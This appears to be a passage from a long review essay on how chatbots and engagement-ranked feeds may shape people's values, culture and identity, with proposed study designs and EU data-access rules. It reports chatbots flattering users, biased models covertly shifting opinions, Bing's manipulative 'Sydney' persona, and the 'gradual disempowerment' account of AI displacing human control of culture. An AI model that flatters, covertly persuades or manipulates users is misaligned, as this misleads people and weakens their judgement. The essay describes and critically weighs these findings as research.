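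Repeated surveys can at least show the order of events. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more in this way tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory, and something else, such as a slowly failing marriage, could produce the same sequence even if the chatbot made no difference.

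Randomised trials can test whether talking to AI causes changes in well-being. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained conversation with AI, one led by Hannah Rose Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to psychological or social well-being. In Luettgau's trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. These results do not show that the conversations were harmful. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which long-term users grew more attached to chatbots but largely kept up their relationships with people.

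This research offers little evidence that companion chatbots give lonely people lasting help, and it has not established that they make most users lonelier. The studies also measured well-being, which can stay the same while someone's values change. A person might be content with a companion that never disagrees and so lose practice at living with people who do, but these studies did not test for that.

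### Covert and open persuasion

The dinner guest asked for a verdict, but many people worry more about chatbots that insert opinions into conversations on other subjects. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with language models that were biased towards one opinion. The models shifted the opinions expressed in the finished texts. By the Claude study's definitions, this is a distortion of action, like the public comment that doesn't express what its author thinks.

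People may resist a chatbot that argues against their views, but a flattering one tells them what they already hope is true, so it can influence them with little concealment.

The participants in Cheng and colleagues' study changed their minds about the question they were discussing, and the Claude users had asked for judgements. By Ammann's test, such influence is easier to defend than hidden influence, because people can see it and argue back. But these cases also show that a chatbot can have a large effect without concealing anything.

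### When it is reasonable to defer

People constantly rely on others' judgement, and often they should. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as disempowering in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents in many things, and some adults freely choose relationships where another person decides. Losing a skill doesn't always matter either. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now that phones have maps, but people still get where they want to go.

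Deferring makes most sense on matters of fact. A woman whose father can no longer live alone may sensibly ask a chatbot what a care home costs, what help the state offers and what each option would involve day to day. If she asks whether she ought to give up her job to look after him, the answer depends on what she thinks a daughter owes her father and how much her work means to her. She could still ask for advice, as people do when they take such questions to priests and wise friends, and Callard's aspirants rely on mentors while they learn to judge for themselves. But a good friend may know her father and will remember her decision in a year, while the chatbot has heard only her side.

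Advice is also worth following only if the adviser would have said something different had the facts been different. Suppose the man from the birthday dinner is as likely to be right as wrong, and his chatbot sides with 90% of people who are in the right (an invented figure) and 51% of those who are in the wrong (the rate Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts). If it sides with him, the probability that he was right rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.51), or 64%. A friend who sided with the same 90% of people in the right, but only 10% of those in the wrong, would raise it to 90%. Participants in the experiments gave the endorsing chatbot's agreement more weight than it deserved. They often called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who saw an adviser as more objective were swayed more.

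A habit of deferring to chatbots could weaken people's judgement even if each piece of advice is sound. Milton and colleagues asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all regular users of chatbots, about dependence on them, and 74 described themselves as dependent. Participants linked dependence to constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing tasks over, and some said they had noticed their own abilities fading. Yet those who called themselves dependent were more likely than others to say they used chatbots to improve their abilities, and they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. The researchers did not test whether anyone's abilities had declined.

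### Chatbots that make people think again

A chatbot can also help people question what they believe. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, participants wrote to the other person in the dispute after reading a chatbot's answer. Of those who read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsing one.

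More apologies do not necessarily mean more reflection. A man who rings his sister to apologise because a chatbot told him he was wrong has accepted its verdict, just as he would have if it had told him he was right and he had stayed angry. An explanation in his own words of what he now sees differently would be better evidence that he had reflected.

The language model that interviewed people about their ideal social media feed came closer to this, since its questions seem to have helped them say what they wanted. But that study didn't cover decisions like whether to forgive a relative or leave a job, and a chatbot that responds to those with more questions may annoy people who came for advice.

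## What could happen to a culture

People draw most of their values from practices and meanings that others developed before them. Feeds and chatbots could change these shared practices and meanings, and so the values available to the next generation, even if they had little effect on any one user.

Suppose the villages in a mountain region have their own wedding songs, in a language with few speakers. Older women lead the singing, girls learn by joining in, and everyone knows which song belongs to which part of the day. In one song, the singers tell the bride to obey her husband's mother.

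### Variation, transmission and selection

Researchers who study cultural evolution use three ideas from biology to explain how such customs change. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines variation as the existence of different customs or ideas in a population, such as two villages' versions of a song. Transmission is how people learn them from each other, by watching or being taught. Selection makes some customs more common because people adopt them more often. In Europe between 1300 and 1600, for example, gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and a revival of classical ideals changed what people selected.

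Recommender systems add little variation of their own, but they influence whom people learn from and which customs spread. A girl who looks for wedding songs online may get the version with the most views, and her view adds to its lead. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study that found X's "who to follow" feature mainly helped accounts that were already the most popular. Singers who post videos also learn what the software promotes, and may cut a twenty-minute song to one minute. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the effect of such ranking on cultural diversity as an open question.

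A chatbot can take part in all three processes. It can write a new verse, teach a girl the words, and determine which songs she hears about when she asks about local weddings. People also select among chatbots by rating their answers, and they may rate a pleasing story about a song's origins above a true one.

Machines sometimes add variety. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, surprised the champion Lee Sedol with a move that it estimated a human would play one time in 10,000. Professionals' play had barely improved since 1950, but after the match it improved sharply. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also invented moves that were new to both people and the program.

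People do not always keep what they learn from a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a 2022 experiment in which people copied an AI's unintuitive but better solution, but later learners did not adopt it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a later experiment in which researchers arranged participants in five "generations" of eight. They put three machines in the first generation of 15 populations and none in another 15. The machines' strategies lasted when people rarely discovered them on their own but could easily learn them and pass them on. These problems had better and worse solutions, unlike cultural choices such as a wedding song.

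### Homogenisation, rapid drift and broken transmission

Worries about AI and culture cover three different harms:

- **Homogenisation** is a loss of difference between groups. Every village ends up singing the version that was most popular online.
- **Rapid drift** is change that happens too fast for people to judge it. New songs replace old ones every season, and nobody sings any of them long enough to learn whether it was worth keeping.
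- **Broken transmission** is a failure to pass on a practice together with the understanding people need to use and revise it. Perfect recordings survive, but nobody can lead the singing or explain why one song comes before another.

Each can happen without the others. A village could lose its songs because its young people leave for the city, without becoming any more like its neighbours.

### Why culture has depended on people

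Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by machines. Their argument about culture has five steps:

1. Ideas and practices spread only if people take them up and pass them on. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses.
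2. Practices that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This limited how harmful a culture could become.
3. Earlier technologies, such as the printing press and the video camera, changed how culture spread, but people still had to create it and pass it on.
4. AI could gradually replace people in every one of these roles.
5. Practices could then spread because AI systems easily understand and reproduce them, even if they harmed people, and the old limit would no longer hold.

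Speed is a separate danger in this account, because even if people still did the selecting, AI systems could generate and test new ideologies or entertainments faster than societies learn to resist the harmful ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to bring AI into culture anyway, because it is cheap, adapts its output to each user, and offers patience and affection that many people cannot find elsewhere. Once much of a society's conversation passes through AI, anyone who avoids AI will be left out.

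In the milder outcome they describe, human culture would flourish but have less influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work and reach wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the extreme outcome, machines would produce culture mostly for one another, and people could neither understand nor benefit from it.

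The limit in the second step, competition between communities, was never strong. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, and families gave it up only after campaigners persuaded them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the protection was imperfect. They also count criticism and education among the ways people steer their culture, and these may have mattered more than competition. AI would weaken them only if people largely stopped arguing with and teaching one another.

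The last step is the most speculative. Feeds rank posts by how people respond, so a machine-made song still has to keep people listening. For a practice to spread among machines while harming people, machines would have to choose for themselves what to copy, or the economy would have to change so much that pleasing people was no longer profitable. Kulveit and colleagues do predict such an economy, so their argument about culture depends partly on their argument about work and money.

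Their early example of a pattern that suits machines is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about it, and the stories became part of the text that later models learn from. A few lines of prompting lead models from other companies to behave similarly. But people spread Sydney because it fascinated them, so it is also an example of human selection.

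*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop position paper, applies the premise about satisfaction to a whole society, which might never notice such a change. Sahoo also says that recommenders have already proved able to radicalise politics and shift elections, but the experiments on X, Facebook and YouTube do not support so strong a claim. Cultural loss may be easier to detect than a loss in one person, because outsiders can count how many girls in the region know the songs and how many versions survive, whether or not anyone there misses them.

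### Writing suggestions that moved Indians towards American styles

The clearest experimental evidence of homogenisation comes from autocomplete, the software that offers to finish a sentence as someone types. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each participant wrote, in English, short pieces about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers gave randomly chosen participants suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

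The researchers scored how similar two essays were by converting each into a list of 3,072 numbers and comparing the lists. They also trained a simple program to guess the writer's country from those numbers.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy in guessing the country, all essays | 90.6% | 83.5% |
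| Program's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indian participants who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

For the emails written with suggestions, the program did little better than if it had answered "India" every time, which would have been right 55% of the time. The emails mentioned no local food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed style as well as subject matter. The suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, so correcting Indian writers' grammar does not explain the result.

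Suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, but moved Americans' writing only 0.12 closer to that of unaided Indians. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. One Indian participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali. Another, with suggestions, wrote about sweets, new clothes, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth", which could describe festivals almost anywhere.

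The effects on what people chose to write about are much less certain than those on style. Three Indians who saw suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none did among those who wrote without them, but these numbers are very small. The study's similarity statistics also look more precise than they are, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate evidence although the same 118 people wrote all of them. The suggestions did not make the writers' vocabulary poorer, and they raised the variety of words in Indian essays to the American level. A text can therefore become richer by one measure while the difference between two groups shrinks.

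Agarwal and colleagues analysed essays but did not measure the writers' values. Someone earning two dollars for the task may accept a bland suggested phrase to finish sooner, and still worship Laxmi at the next Diwali. The missing detail would have a greater effect on people who learn about Diwali from the essay, and on any model trained on it.

### Models that learn from their own output

Future models will train on a mixture of human and machine writing, because the two are increasingly hard to separate online. Brinkmann and colleagues describe how repeated training on machine-made text can narrow a model's output to a few common forms, a process researchers call model collapse. It happens when a model slightly exaggerates whatever is most common and the next model learns from the exaggeration.

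Suppose 60% of the texts about the region's weddings describe version A of a song and 40% describe version B. Suppose also that a model trained on texts in which A has share x describes A with this frequency:

share of A in the output = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

The formula is invented, but it represents a bias towards the more common version. The table compares models trained only on the previous model's output with models trained half on that output and half on the original human texts.

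| Share of the output that describes version A | Trained only on the previous model | Trained half on human texts |
|---|---|---|
| First model (trained on human texts) | 69% | 69% |
| Second model | 84% | 77% |
| Third model | 96% | 82% |
| Fourth model | 99.8% | 86% |
| In the long run | 100% | 90% |

A steady supply of human writing therefore stops version B from vanishing, although B still ends up with a quarter of the attention it began with. This protection fails if people start to copy the models. If villagers learn the songs from a chatbot and then post what they learned, human writing shifts towards A too, and it and the models' output keep reinforcing each other. This is what researchers mean when they warn that AI could lock in a culture's beliefs or customs.

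*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites evidence for parts of this loop. Experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as people repeatedly interacted with an AI, and that participants did not realise how much it had influenced them. Other research found that scientists who adopt AI finish established lines of work faster but explore a narrower range of questions. These studies do not show a whole culture locking in.

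Some things also help preserve cultural differences. People often copy their neighbours rather than the majority of a whole region, so villages can stay different from one another even when each is uniform. Brinkmann and colleagues think machines could use similar strategies. Developers can also give rare material more weight in training.

Guilbeault and colleagues distinguish AI as a mirror, which measures a culture, from AI as an engine, which changes it. The same model can do both. A model trained on the region's songs might describe them accurately at first, but once girls learn from it, its description influences what they sing. The researchers half-jokingly call this an uncertainty principle: the better such tools describe a culture, the harder it becomes to predict how it will change. They conclude that attempts to steer a culture with AI may not work as intended.

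### Children who would rather ask a machine

Model collapse affects what models contain, but a culture also depends on whom children ask when they have questions. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment that Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues published in September 2026. They tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds in Uppsala, Sweden. Each child could ask either a parent, who waited in a nearby room with a phone, or ChatGPT, which answered aloud from a tablet, and only the one the child chose would reply.

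There were seven questions of each type. Factual questions included how far away the moon is, and personal ones included the child's first word. Social questions were about reading other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The study's scores work out at these averages:

| Type of question | Times six-year-olds chose ChatGPT, out of 7 | Times eight-year-olds chose ChatGPT, out of 7 |
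|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Social | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Personal | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The researchers had expected children to prefer the AI for factual questions and a parent for personal ones, but made no prediction about social questions. The children treated social questions much like factual ones. Most of them (82%) said the AI could make mistakes, so they were not simply naive about it. One said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

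A child's question about a classmate who stares has no single right answer. A parent may draw on what happened at school last week, and the parent's answer also shows the child what the family considers rude or kind. *Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing* argues that chatbots' answers lack this background because chatbots have no lived experience, personal stakes or cultural setting. But parents can also pass on prejudice, or tell a worried child to stop fussing.

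The study measured whom children asked, not what they learned or came to value. It used one chatbot in one Swedish university city. The children had just chatted for about five minutes with the AI, which had their names and interests, but they had no similar conversation with their parent beforehand. The AI's novelty may also have attracted them, since they could talk to their parent any day. Nobody asked them why they chose as they did. Outside the study, a child who wonders about a stare on the walk home may ask whoever is there.

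Other research suggests that the preference for machines on factual matters is not limited to Uppsala. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), by the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman, reports that by the age of seven children often prefer technology to teachers, friends or other people for facts, and even for predictions about the future. eSafety's *Talking to machines* reports on a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, conducted in February and March 2026. Of those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a situation. The survey does not show that they had stopped asking people, and some may have asked the chatbot questions they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

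### Change, revival and unjust customs

Defenders of feeds and chatbots can point out that cultures have always changed, usually without anyone planning it. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws on the view that languages change as an unintended result of many people's attempts to communicate, and treats machine-written text as one more contribution. It therefore proposes ways to separate changes caused by machines from those that would have happened anyway. Agarwal and colleagues could do this for essays because some of their participants wrote without AI suggestions. Nobody can observe how the mountain region would have changed without phones, and its songs may have been fading since people there first bought radios.

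Feeds can also help small cultures survive. A singer's granddaughter who has moved abroad can still hear the songs and find others who speak the language. Kulveit and colleagues describe Indigenous artists who use digital media to share knowledge and strengthen ties between tribes. Brinkmann and colleagues report that people have used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. But these models represent a language poorly when little has been written in it, so a chatbot that edits a villager's prose might replace local words that were rare in its training data. A small culture is likely to gain most when its own speakers choose the material and correct the result.

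A loss of variety may do no visible harm for a long time. Schmer-Galunder compares it to German scientific forestry, in which foresters planted timber trees in rows and cleared away everything else. Timber production rose, and the method became a model for the world. The soil degraded and the forests began to die only after several generations. The comparison is a useful warning against judging by early results, but it proves little about culture, because people, unlike trees, can notice that something is missing and borrow customs from elsewhere or revive old ones, if somebody recorded or remembers them.

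Homogenisation can also be a gain where a custom is unjust. A feed might show a girl that brides elsewhere are not told to obey their husbands' mothers, even if her region loses some good melodies along with that advice.

Measures against one harm can make another worse. A chatbot that taught a single standard version of each song would help pass the songs on but make the villages more alike. Paying every village to invent new songs would increase variety but speed up drift. Assistants that anchor people to their earlier values, like those in the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, might slow drift but would also keep the song about obedience in use for longer. Recordings and chatbots can preserve the words, but for girls to both know the songs and be free to change them, they need singers who will answer when a girl asks why the bride should obey.

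## How effects on values and identity could be studied

Experiments with feeds and chatbots have mostly measured opinions, moods and intentions. Studying values takes other measures and more time, and critics have to say beforehand what they expect to find. Their argument makes at least five predictions about people who use engagement-ranked feeds, compared with similar people who don't:

- They take up fewer interests unlike the ones they already have.
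- They give up demanding activities sooner.
- They make commitments with less exploration, or make none.
- They have more trouble explaining why they care about the things they value.
- They are just as satisfied, or more so.

The last prediction distinguishes this worry from ordinary complaints about feeds. If heavy users explored less and were also unhappy, a satisfaction survey alone would reveal the harm.

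### Measuring values and identity

Lerman wants researchers to measure behaviour, preferences and values separately. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational they are from behaviour without making assumptions about how people ought to choose. For example, if a listener stops playing Bartók, researchers can't tell from the listening log alone whether the listener's preferences changed or their willpower lapsed.

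The best-known questionnaire on values is Shalom Schwartz's. In its portrait version, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to keep up family customs, and say how similar each person is to them. Researchers usually subtract a respondent's average answer, because some people rate themselves as similar to every portrait. The scores therefore show how people rank values against one another. They work well for comparing large groups, but the 21-item version has only two or three portraits for each value, so an individual's scores are noisy. The values are also broad, so someone could give up music, chess and Portuguese and still rank independence above security. Nor does the questionnaire measure how people came to hold their values, so a cult member could give the same answers as someone who reached those values alone.

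Researchers also have to decide which values to look for. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list about thirty that matter for recommender systems, including tradition, self-expression and personal growth. They based the list partly on a workshop whose participants nearly all lived in the United States. They also identify better measurement of values as one of the field's open problems.

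The Self-Concept Clarity Scale, which Jennifer Campbell and colleagues published in 1996, has 12 statements, such as "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another". It suits repeated surveys because it is short and people's answers are fairly stable over several months. But a high score isn't always a good sign. A teenager who has never questioned their parents' religion may score higher than one who has just begun to doubt it, so scores could rise if feeds stopped people from questioning themselves.

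Researchers therefore need to measure exploration and commitment too. The Dimensions of Identity Development Scale, by Koen Luyckx and colleagues (2008), has 25 statements about a person's plans for life. It separates exploring in breadth from exploring in depth, and making a commitment from identifying with it. It also measures "ruminative" exploration, in which people keep worrying about their choices without making progress. A feed full of alternatives might increase useful exploration or only the ruminative kind. The scale is limited by its reliance on what people say about themselves. A girl who has watched a hundred videos about marine biology may feel that she has explored it, so researchers should also record what people try.

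No standard questionnaire measures people's preferences about their own preferences. Researchers could ask people which interests they would like to have more or less of in a year, and which influences they would welcome, then follow up a year later. The answers may be unreliable, because people resolve conflicts between what they want and what they wish they wanted differently depending on how the conflict is presented. The strength of each preference also matters. Franklin and colleagues think a faint wish to like something should not automatically outweigh a strong dislike of it.

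Asking people later whether they regret a change is simple, but they may approve only because they have changed, like the new vampires in L. A. Paul's thought experiment. They may also misremember what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high-school students changed their minds about school busing after a discussion, then remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been. Researchers should therefore record in advance which changes people want. A change that someone neither wanted beforehand nor endorses afterwards is fairly clearly a loss. If the two answers conflict, the data can't show which one should count.

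Questionnaires also don't measure whether people can give reasons for what they value. Interviewers could ask for these reasons, and raters who don't know which feed each person used could score the answers.

### What each design can identify

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Whether a training method would exploit an influence on preferences | How strong that influence is in real people |
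| Automated accounts | What a platform shows an account with a known history | How a person would respond |
| Artificial feeds | How one feature, such as rank, affects immediate choices | Effects that take months |
| Browser extensions that re-rank real feeds | How ranking affects people on platforms they already use | Effects on phone apps, or of changes in what everyone posts |
| Paid deactivation | The effect of leaving a platform | Whether the ranking, the other users or the extra free time mattered |
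| Long panels | Whether use changes before values or after | Whether one caused the other |
| Natural experiments | The effect of a change that reaches a whole population | The separate effect of anything else that changed at the time |

Automated accounts are a good way to test whether a feed narrows. Researchers can program one account to watch only gardening videos and another to watch a mixture, and record what the platform offers each one next. But these accounts can't show how a person's interest in gardening would grow or fade in response to the videos.

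Artificial feeds can reveal influences that people don't notice. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Americans screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%, though participants rarely gave position as a reason. Their ratings of a post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not depend on its position. Researchers who had only asked people what influenced them would have missed the effect. But participants had just two minutes with each screenshot, so the experiment can't show how years of such choices affect a person.

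Browser extensions that re-rank real feeds can run for months and record in detail what people see. During the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items that participants saw, and put a survey question into their feeds every week. A similar record could show whether someone's feed narrowed before their interests did.

Paid deactivation is better for finding out which activities social media feeds displace. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, but also watched more television alone.

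New rules for teenagers may provide natural experiments. Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) describes a settlement in which Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. The proposed EU KIDS Act would introduce age restrictions for platforms and chatbots, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

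Comparing children just below an age limit with children just above it reveals little about long-term effects, because two children born a week apart get access a week apart and have had almost the same experience by adulthood. To study a whole adolescence, researchers would have to compare different birth years or countries, which also differ in other ways. Outages create even shorter differences in access. Facebook's outage in October 2021 lasted about six hours and would have changed hardly anyone's values.

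### What people would have valued otherwise

Nobody can observe what the Bartók listener would have come to love if the friend had never played the recording. Researchers can instead randomly assign people to groups and compare the groups, but this gives only an average effect. Suppose a feed broadens the interests of a third of teenagers and narrows those of another third by the same amount. The average effect is zero, although two-thirds of them have changed. Researchers can look for this by comparing how widely the results vary in each group. They can also specify in advance which people they expect to respond differently, such as LGBTQ teenagers in small towns.

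The results also depend on what replaces the feed. Switching people to a chronological feed tests the effect of the ranking, while taking away their phones also tests the effect of losing everything else they use a phone for.

In rich countries, the few teenagers who have never used a feed often come from unusual families, such as strictly religious ones, so they make a poor comparison group. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri and colleagues used the differences in timing to show that its arrival worsened students' mental health. They did not measure values, and Facebook at first had no ranked feed. Researchers may now be able to make a similar comparison for companion chatbots if they survey children before they start using them.

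If an experiment changes only some pupils' feeds, those pupils still hear about their classmates' feeds, which makes the effect look smaller. Assigning whole year groups to the same feed reduces this problem.

Long studies also lose people. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 16,823 responses to its first survey and 3,739 to its last. Its dropouts resembled the people who stayed, but dropout would be a greater concern in a study of commitment, because people who give up demanding activities may also give up long surveys.

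### How many people a study needs

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would give a false positive one time in twenty if there were no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

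| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 390 |
| 0.12 | about 1,100 |
| 0.03 | about 17,400 |

Turning on X's algorithm had an effect of 0.12 on opinions, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had an effect of roughly 0.03 on polarisation. Detecting an effect a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many people.

A study needs fewer people if it measures the outcome at the start as well as the end. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. Dropout increases the number to recruit. If 40% of people drop out, a study that needs 1,100 people has to recruit about 1,800. If only half the people in one group use the feed they were assigned, and the rest carry on as before, the measured effect is half as large and the study needs four times as many people.

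### A study of adolescents

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling the user (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). This makes a long study of teenagers practical, because researchers could change what they see without a company's help.

Researchers could survey pupils at 12, before most platforms allow them to join, and follow them until they are 17. In half of the schools, chosen at random, the team would help families of 13-year-olds switch their apps to unprofiled feeds, which are not personalised, and keep that setting. Families at the other schools would get the same help when the study ended. An unprofiled feed may still favour whatever is popular, so the study would test the effect of personalisation, which is only part of engagement optimisation.

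Every year, pupils would answer the questionnaires on values, self-concept clarity, exploration and satisfaction. Interviewers would ask some of them why they care about something they value. At 16, every pupil could take ten free lessons in something they had never tried, such as welding or the cello, and the team would record who was still doing it six months later.

To detect an average effect of 0.12, the study would need about 2,800 pupils in 28 schools for each group. This assumes that 100 pupils join at each school, 30% of them leave before the end, 2% of the variation in results lies between schools, and first and last answers have a correlation of 0.5. A well-funded team could manage a study that large. If only half of the families kept the unprofiled feeds, the effect on those who did would have to be about 0.24 to produce the same average.

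The main ethical limit is that researchers can't give children a feed to find out whether it harms them, so they can only help some families avoid it. Parents would have to consent, and pupils would have to agree for themselves each year, because agreeing at 12 shouldn't bind them at 16. Anyone could switch back to the personalised feed, which matters most for a gay teenager whose feed is their main contact with people like them. Parents should not see such a pupil's answers. The team would also need a plan for responding when surveys reveal abuse or self-harm, and should leave private messages alone, since the friends who wrote them have not consented.

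Before the study began, researchers and critics would publish which results would change their minds. The main outcomes would be breadth of exploration, persistence with the new activity, and the quality of the reasons pupils give. An estimated difference of zero on all three, with a margin of error of about 0.08 standard deviations either way, would count heavily against the claim that personalised feeds weaken the average teenager's ability to form values. If pupils with personalised feeds explored more or persisted longer, the evidence against the claim would be stronger still. If they did worse and were also less satisfied, the feeds would have done harm, but critics would have been wrong that satisfaction hides it.

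A null result would still leave room for harm to a minority, but critics who claimed such harm would need separate evidence for it.

### Access to platform data

Surveys can't show what a feed contained. Researchers used to collect much of that data themselves, but as Boutopoulou recounts, X withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two other routes. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees most of the big platforms, researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts. For any other data, a national regulator must first vet them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, ask only for what they need,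 study a "systemic risk" in the EU, and publish their results free of charge.

The second route could be very useful for research on values. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what vetted researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of companies' A/B tests. These tests are randomised experiments that companies have already run, and they might show, for example, whether versions of a feed that brought more people back also narrowed what those people watched.

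A study of values fits the law awkwardly because the systemic risks that Peers lists include harm to fundamental rights, to minors and to people's "physical and mental well-being", but not to values or identity. Researchers could apply under minors or rights. Well-being is a poor fit because the critics argue that well-being may not fall.

So far the second route has produced little. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on the day the EU's portal opened, 28 October 2025. The Irish regulator refused the application in February, finding that they had failed five of the seven criteria. It did not accept their proof that they worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of its official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's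 lawyers from the start.

Regulators had received 49 data access applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Enforcement has concentrated on public data. The Commission fined X, then in July accepted its compliance plan and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

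Access to chatbot conversations is even less certain. Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has formally designated as very large (European Commission, 2025). Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT became the first chatbot to receive this designation, on 31 August 2026. Article 40 does not cover chatbots without it, such as Claude and Character.AI.

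It is unsettled whether the law covers ChatGPT's logs. The Commission's examples of data do not mention conversations with a chatbot, but the list is open-ended, and "engagement histories" could include them. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the EU's rules never define "data", and that companies prefer to read it as aggregated, anonymised sets they have prepared. The Commission also classed ChatGPT as a search engine, calling it a "hybrid service" in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI might therefore argue that the rules do not cover conversations in which the chatbot searches for nothing, such as one about a user's marriage. The extra duties apply from January 2027, so regulators have yet to decide such a case.

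For now, research on real conversations depends mostly on companies that study their own chatbots, as Anthropic did with Claude, or on users who download their chat histories and donate them. Donors can first delete anything that embarrasses them, and may well remove the conversations in which they asked a chatbot how to live.

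## What designers and lawmakers propose

Designers who want to change feeds and chatbots mostly propose giving users more say over ranking or limiting how much software may change a person. Lawmakers have mostly restricted particular features, especially for children.

### Feeds ranked by the values users choose

The simplest alternative to ranking by engagement is to ask people what they want to see. On Twitter this produced a calmer feed, but one with fewer posts from the user's political opponents. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that asks about values instead of posts. It uses 19 values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, achievement and caring. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, depending on how strongly the post supports it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and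 the software ranks posts by:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the post's score for value i and wᵢ is the user's weight for that value. Suppose a user sets tradition to 1 and pleasure to −0.5. A recording of an old wedding song that scores 5 for tradition and 2 for pleasure gets 5 − 1 = 4. A pool party post that scores 0 for tradition and 6 for pleasure gets −3. The formula looks like X's, but the user sets the weights, which apply to the values a post expresses instead of what the user will probably do.

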